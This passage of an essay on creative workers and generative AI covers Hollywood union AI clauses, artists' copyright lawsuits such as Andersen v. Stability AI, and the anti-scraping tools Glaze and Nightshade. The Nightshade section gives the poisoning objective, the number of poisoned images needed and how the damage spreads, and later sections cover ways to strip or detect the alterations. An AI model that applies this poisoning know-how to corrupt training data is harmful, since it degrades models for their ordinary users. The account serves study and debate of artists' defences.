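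The union had expected to seek a payment equal to an actor's wage whenever a producer used a synthetic performer. People called this the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, a computer-made "actress" widely publicized in 2025. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused, partly because they regarded synthetic performers as still hypothetical. Instead, producers stated that they do not intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show this added value over both a real actor and a digital replica of one. If a producer breaks the agreement, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wage an actor would have earned.

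Nobody defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, sees the vagueness as a deterrent because a producer cannot predict how an arbitrator will rule. He expects the process to take about a month. The uncertainty and delay could well discourage a producer with a shooting schedule to keep. The protection would be weaker if synthetic performers became so cheap that a production could absorb the delay and the damages, or if an arbitrator accepted lower cost as a form of value.

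The actors' clause on training licences applies only when a producer sells performances to an unaffiliated company to train an AI system that the public can use. In September 2024 the studio Lionsgate arranged for the AI company Runway to train a model on its film library for the studio's own use. A private model of that kind seems to fall outside the clause.

SAG-AFTRA members approved the new contract by 91.4 per cent to 8.6 per cent, but *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* gives the turnout as only 19.3 per cent. About 30 per cent of eligible members had voted for the 2023 contract, and fewer than 18 per cent voted for this one. The share of eligible members voting against fell even more steeply, so the low turnout does not suggest widespread opposition.

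### A precedent, if the studios keep to it

Brookings called the writers' 2023 contract a historic precedent with lessons for workers in many other industries. It was the first union contract with detailed limits on generative AI, and it showed that workers didn't have to wait and see what employers did with the technology. But Brookings also identified advantages that most workers lack. The studios wanted human writers involved for the sake of copyright, which isn't a concern for a company replacing its customer service staff. The writers were also still hard to replace. Raphael Bob-Waksberg, creator of the series *BoJack Horseman*, said the studios would choose writers over machines "because they know the machines aren't good enough" yet. If he was right, the union's bargaining power on AI peaked in 2023 and will fall as the models improve.

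The documentary maker Alex Winter objected that the deal relies on the studios' good faith. This is a serious problem for the disclosure rule, because a writer who receives a ten-page outline cannot reliably tell whether an executive or a chatbot wrote it. A studio that passes off a chatbot's outline as an executive's work may save on the writer's fee. The union can demand information under labour law, but only if it has some reason to suspect a breach. Copyright gives studios a motive to keep honest internal records, but not a motive to show them to the writer.

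Socialist critics attacked the 2026 deals as well. The training clauses are the easiest part to criticise, because a right to discuss a licence after learning of it leaves the decision with the studio. The contracts' length is another weakness, since both unions agreed to wait four years before negotiating again. Jackie Penn, a television writer, told Brookings that the union had to win AI terms in 2023 because waiting three years for the next chance "would have been too late."

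There is little public evidence of whether the AI terms are being enforced. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, updated on 13 November 2026, the WGA promises to enforce them strongly. The page lists court briefs, letters to studios and support for bills in Congress, but no arbitration over an AI draft. Studios may be obeying the rule, or writers may not know when someone breaks it. SAG-AFTRA has fought more openly. In May 2025 it filed a labour charge against a subsidiary of Epic Games over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the game *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the original voice, had agreed to the use, but the union complained that the company had not bargained before using AI to replace work its members could have done.

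If the film unions learn that an employer has broken an agreement, they can take the case to an arbitrator. The knitters could not do this when hosiers broke their price agreements.

### Studios' use of AI and the loss of jobs

Since the strikes, studios' best-documented uses of AI have been in visual effects, which the writers' and actors' contracts barely cover. In July 2025 Netflix said it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*, and that the shot took a tenth of the usual time. Effects artists have the most to lose from this. TheWrap found studios experimenting more with AI in 2026, though the studios said they were not yet replacing actors with synthetic performers. AI writing is harder to track, since viewers can't see whether a chatbot produced an outline.

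Work in Hollywood has meanwhile fallen sharply. The WGA counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in 2022–23. FilmLA, which issues filming permits in the Los Angeles area, recorded 19,694 days of location shooting in 2025, 16 per cent fewer than in 2024.

AI can explain very little of the first fall. The strikes stopped production for months of that season, and streaming companies were already ordering fewer series after years of heavy losses. Writers' conditions had begun to decline even earlier. Brookings reports that half of television writers earned only the union minimum in recent years, up from a third in 2013–14, as streaming brought shorter seasons and smaller staffs. Los Angeles has also lost filming to places with lower costs and larger tax credits, which moves jobs without automating them.

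AI's share of the losses since then is harder to estimate. Faster effects work and quicker outlines would lead to smaller crews and shorter writers' rooms, but so would ordinary cost-cutting. The unions' AI terms would not prevent most such losses, because they govern what a studio owes the people it hires and, apart from the minimum staffs and the rules on extras, do little to control how many it must hire.

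## What the artists' lawsuits, campaigns and image-protection tools won

Freelance illustrators had no union contract and could not threaten to strike, so they sued the AI companies, petitioned publishers and lawmakers, and altered their own pictures to spoil them as training material.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

Andersen, McKernan and Ortiz brought their January 2023 lawsuit on behalf of a proposed class of artists, which their lawyers now think runs into the millions. They mainly claimed that Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt had infringed copyright through the training of image generators. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists their other claims. The artists argued that pictures generated "in the style" of an artist also infringed copyright, and that the companies had competed unfairly and violated the artists' right to control commercial use of their names. They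 also invoked the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids stripping copyright information from a work, and accused DeviantArt of breaching its own privacy policy.

Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' claims in October 2023. He dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims because they had not registered their pictures with the US Copyright Office, which American artists must do before they can sue. He limited Andersen's claim to the images she had registered, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit* (2023). He also dismissed all claims against Midjourney and DeviantArt, but let the artists try again. Crowell's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* explains that Andersen could still pursue her claim that Stability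 AI had infringed her copyright by training on her work.

The artists then filed a longer complaint with more plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. One new plaintiff was Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter whose name people often typed into image generators to get fantasy scenes. In August 2024 Orrick let the copyright claims proceed. He found it plausible that distributing a model amounts to distributing the pictures used to train it, but JIPEL, a New York University law journal, notes that this depends on whether the pictures remain in the model in some form. Orrick left that question for later. He dismissed the DMCA claims because he read the law as covering only identical copies. The artists then dropped those claims while an appeals court considered the same point in another case, as Mondaq's *Andersen Plaintiffs Strategically Dismiss 1202(b)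 Claims Pending Interlocutory Appeal in Github Case* describes.

By January 2026 the case had eight plaintiffs, including Ortiz but not McKernan, according to the two sides' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). They now also accuse Midjourney of copying their "trade dress", a distinctive look that trademark law can protect, and of misleading people into thinking they endorse its product. The trade dress claim matters because it directly targets imitation of style.

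The court once planned a trial for September 2026. On 28 September 2026, Judge Orrick postponed the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). At that hearing, the two sides will argue whether the artists can sue as a group and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He has set no trial date, but wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." The artists had asked for this delay and for an earlier one in February. They complained that Stability AI had handed over about 100 terabytes of training data without an index, while the companies blamed the artists for the slow pace. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits, called the case the first copyright suit against generative-AI companies and put it last in line for a fair-use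 ruling.

### What other copyright owners got

Book authors have won far more money. In August 2025 a group of them reached a settlement with the AI company Anthropic (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Settlement in Principle*, 2025). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) dates the final approval to July 2026. But the payment was for downloading pirated books, not for training AI on books, which the judge had already ruled was fair use.

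The settlement is a poor guide to what illustrators can expect. The companies behind Stable Diffusion took pictures from public web pages, not from a pirate library. The settlement also paid about $3,000 per book only for books whose copyright was registered in time, and many illustrators have never registered their work.

Getty Images, the photo agency, can afford far more lawyers than an illustrator can, but it has not won quickly either. During a London trial in 2025, it dropped its claim that training the model infringed its copyright, because Stability AI had done the training outside Britain. It then withdrew a separate suit in Delaware and sued in California instead, apparently hoping for a faster court, according to the litigation blog IP/DE (2025). In April 2026 a judge there let most of the case go ahead. More than 12 million photographs are at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's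 *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). The trial is due in January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, calling its image generator a "bottomless pit of plagiarism". Film studios have an advantage over most illustrators because copyright can protect a famous character. The University of Cambridge notes in an article on image protection that copyright does not protect a style. An illustrator may therefore have no copyright claim over a generated image that imitates her style without reproducing a particular drawing. Her case then depends on the copying during training.

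### Testimony, petitions and withdrawal

Ortiz called for consent, credit and payment in Senate testimony in July 2023, but Congress has so far left the question to the courts. In 2024 California passed a law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. This gives artists some of the openness they wanted, but it is hard to attribute the law to Ortiz's testimony.

In May 2023, Molly Crabapple and the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting, a journalism organisation, published an open letter asking publishers and newsrooms to pledge to use only illustrations made by people. Editors who ignored it risked some embarrassment but no work stoppage, and no publisher's policy can clearly be traced to it.

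Artists have had more success with institutions that depend on them. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on the creative economy, cites San Diego Comic-Con's ban on AI art at its 2026 event. Artists had objected to an earlier rule that let exhibitors show AI pictures but not sell them. The portfolio site ArtStation also depends on artists, but when they flooded it with anti-AI images in late 2022, it banned the images. In 2025, after a craze for imitations of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, OpenAI announced that it would block some requests for pictures in the style of living artists. Legal caution may explain that decision just as well as the artists' campaign does.

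Some people have withdrawn their work altogether. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) calls this a "data strike" and cites fan-fiction writers who took down their public stories. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) adds paywalls and limits on web crawlers as other ways to withhold work. An illustrator who withdraws her work risks losing income, because clients find her through the pictures she posts. In a survey of more than 1,100 artists reported in *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), over 95 per cent posted their work online. About half of those had removed some of it or expected to, and 55 per cent of that group thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers.

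### Glaze

Shan belonged to a University of Chicago computer security lab led by Ben Zhao. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, Zhao offered his help at a public discussion before Ortiz filed her lawsuit. He suggested software to track how much of an artist's work a model had used, so that the artist could claim a share of the profit. Ortiz preferred something more "fun," so that if anyone put her name in a prompt, "bananas would come out."

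Glaze is a milder version of that idea. It is meant to counter fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing image generator further on one artist's work. This needs as few as 20 pictures and takes under 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. A part of the generator called the feature extractor turns each picture into a set of numbers, or features, that describe its content and style, and the generator learns from these. Glaze "cloaks" a picture by making a change that people barely notice but that shifts these numbers a long way.

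The software first picks a style T unlike the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's, and uses a generator to redraw the picture x in that style. If Φ stands for the feature extractor and Ω(x, T) for the redrawn picture, Glaze then looks for a change d that solves this problem:

minimise the distance between Φ(x + d) and Φ(Ω(x, T)), while keeping the visibility of d below a limit p

Both pictures show the same scene, so nearly all of the change is in style. A generator fine-tuned on the cloaked pictures learns a style closer to Van Gogh's and produces it when a user types the artist's name.

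Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on the work of four living artists and 195 historical ones, then asked artists to judge the imitations. With the limit on alteration, p, set at 0.05, the judges rated the protection successful in about 94 per cent of cases for the living artists, against 5 per cent without Glaze. The protection still worked in 87 per cent of cases when the artist had used Glaze on only a quarter of the pictures, and in at least 85 per cent when the imitator tried to remove the alterations. More than 92 per cent of artists said they would post pictures altered to that limit. Many of the judges feared for their jobs, so they were not neutral, and they counted a poor imitation as a success for Glaze even if it was not in a different style.

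### Nightshade

Glaze protects one artist from imitators, but does little to stop a company from training a general model on everybody's work. For that the same laboratory built Nightshade, which poisons training data. The software alters a picture of a dog so that its features match those of a cat, while people still see a dog and the caption still reads "dog". The calculation resembles the one in Glaze:

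minimise the distance between F(x + d) and F(a), while keeping the visibility of d below a limit p

Here F is the feature extractor and a is a generated picture of a cat. A model trained on enough of these examples produces a cat when prompted for a dog.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small number of poisoned pictures can affect a model trained on billions, because any single subject makes up very little of the total. In one widely used collection of 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dragon" appeared in about 0.05 per cent of captions. Corrupting a subject by putting the wrong captions on pictures took 500 to 1,000 examples. With the Nightshade technique, 50 gave a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent, and about 100 were usually enough. The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled requests for dragons. Poisoning 250 subjects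 in the same model, with 100 pictures each, made its output worse for every kind of request.

These low numbers come from small training runs, in which the researchers either trained a model from scratch on a million pictures or updated an existing one with 100,000. In the from-scratch tests, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean ones, and was about 2 per cent of the clean pictures related to the subject. The collection of 600 million pictures has roughly 620,000 related to dragons, so corrupting that subject would take some 12,000 poisoned pictures at the same ratio. Thousands of artists could supply them, but only if they targeted the same subject in the same way.

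Both programs are free, and artists took them up quickly. Glaze passed 740,000 downloads within about three months of its release in March 2023, and Nightshade had 250,000 in its first five days. By June 2025 their combined downloads had passed 8.8 million, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025). It is hard to tell from download counts how many poisoned pictures have reached a commercial model, or whether they harmed it.

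### How well the protection holds

Independent tests have been much less favourable. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tried to imitate ten artists from pictures protected by Glaze and two similar tools, using only ordinary image-processing software that predated the tools. People then compared each result with an imitation based on unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, people would be expected to prefer the imitation from protected pictures half the time. With the best single technique for getting round the protection, the median rate was above 40 per cent for every tool. For Glaze, it was 30 per cent even with no attempt to get round the protection.

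Hönig and colleagues think the weakness is permanent because the artist has to act first. Once somebody has downloaded a picture, its protection stays the same while methods for removing it improve. They also worry that artists will trust the tools and publish work they would otherwise have withheld.

The Glaze Project released a stronger version, 2.1, in response. It replied that removing the cloak also removes detail, especially in textured work, though it conceded that pictures with flat colours are more vulnerable. It mainly argued that imperfect protection is still worth having, as with antivirus software and spam filters, which people use although attackers sometimes beat them. The makers had promised only a stopgap until the law protected artists.

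Whether Glaze helps artists depends on what they would do without it. Artists who have to post pictures to find clients lose only a few minutes and a little image quality by cloaking them. But someone who would otherwise have kept a portfolio offline could be worse off relying on Glaze to post it, especially since protection varies widely between artists and they can't easily check how well their own work is protected.

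In 2025, researchers at Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio tested Nightshade with LightShed, a program they built to recognise poisoned pictures and clean them. It identified 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures, and their paper, *LightShed*, reports no false alarms. A company that can clean poisoned pictures has no need to throw them away, which undercuts Shan and colleagues' earlier argument that detection would still serve artists because companies would discard the pictures they caught. The LightShed researchers say they published their work to encourage better tools.

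### Nightshade and machine-breaking

Nightshade is the closest parallel in this dispute to the Luddites' frame-breaking, though its makers reject part of the comparison. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) reproduces their statement that the goal is "not to break models" but to make unlicensed training costly enough that companies would rather pay for a licence. Cartoon Brew's *Artists Can Now Use Nightshade, A Tool That Corrupts Image-Generating AI Models* adds that the group is not against AI and uses open-source AI in its own software.

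This stated goal strengthens the comparison with the Nottinghamshire knitters, who spared the frames of hosiers who paid the agreed price. Nightshade is similarly selective, since it poses little risk to a company that trains only on licensed pictures.

Unlike a Luddite who broke into a hosier's workshop and destroyed his property, an artist who uses Nightshade alters her own picture, and the damage happens only if a company copies it. The Week's *Nightshade* reports that Zhao compared this to "putting hot sauce in your lunch" to stop colleagues stealing it from the office fridge. The comparison understates the harm a little, because a poisoned model would also work badly for its ordinary users.

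Nightshade is also a weaker bargaining tool than frame-breaking. Smashing a frame was certain to stop work, and the knitters could promise to leave the rest alone once a hosier agreed to terms. Artists cannot tell whether the poisoning has worked, have nobody to negotiate with, and cannot recall pictures already in circulation.

Zhao's work has created one problem for the artists. They wanted him as an expert witness in their lawsuit, but a magistrate judge barred him from seeing the companies' most confidential material. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Orrick agreed that Zhao's work put him in an "adversarial posture" towards the companies. Zhao can still testify, but without access to that material. Five months later, the artists gave the difficulty of finding a qualified expert willing to testify as a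 reason they needed more time.

### Copyright or bargaining

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow sympathises with the artists but thinks they are relying on the wrong law. In a 2023 essay, *Copyright won't solve creators' Generative AI problem*, he argued that a new right to control AI training would end up with the companies that buy creative work. A handful of publishers and studios dominate each market, so they could demand the right in every contract, and an artist who refused would lose the job. He compares it to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies take. He would rather artists bargained collectively, as the screenwriters did.

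His argument is strongest for artists like Ortiz when they work on films, because the studio usually owns their drawings and can license them to an AI company without paying the artist. Events outside Hollywood also support his faith in unions. In a 2025 vote by members of Equity, the British performers' union, 99 per cent of voters said they were prepared to take industrial action over AI, and the following year Equity welcomed an improved offer from producers, according to announcements cited in *Dream machine*.

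The artists' best answer is that they cannot bargain collectively as the screenwriters did. US law treats most illustrators as independent businesses, so they could face a price-fixing case if they agreed on prices or refused work together. Doctorow wants the law changed, but that could take longer than the lawsuit. Illustrators already own the copyright in their work unless they have signed it away, and three people can sue without anyone's permission. Many artists would also accept a licence. One, quoted by Shan and colleagues, "would have no problem" with AI if companies asked permission and paid.

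A licence would not necessarily protect artists' jobs, however, because the pictures they sold would help to improve a product that competes with them. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) states this danger in its title. A single payment for past pictures would be poor compensation for lost commissions. The screenwriters' clause on AI drafts protects their fees for future jobs, but no copyright ruling would do the same for illustrators.

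### Illustrators' work and pay

Illustrators have been losing work while these efforts continue. In the survey for the Glaze paper, 24 per cent of artists thought AI had already affected their job security, and another 53 per cent expected it to within three years. In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members. Of the illustrators who replied, 26 per cent had lost work to generative AI and 37 per cent said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower.

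In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling on a large online marketplace for freelancers fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared, relative to advertisements for work that AI could not easily do. The study ends in mid-2023, when the generators were far worse than they are now, and it covers cheap online jobs more than book covers or film design. Pay is harder to track than advertisements, because the main US government survey of wages by occupation leaves out the self-employed.
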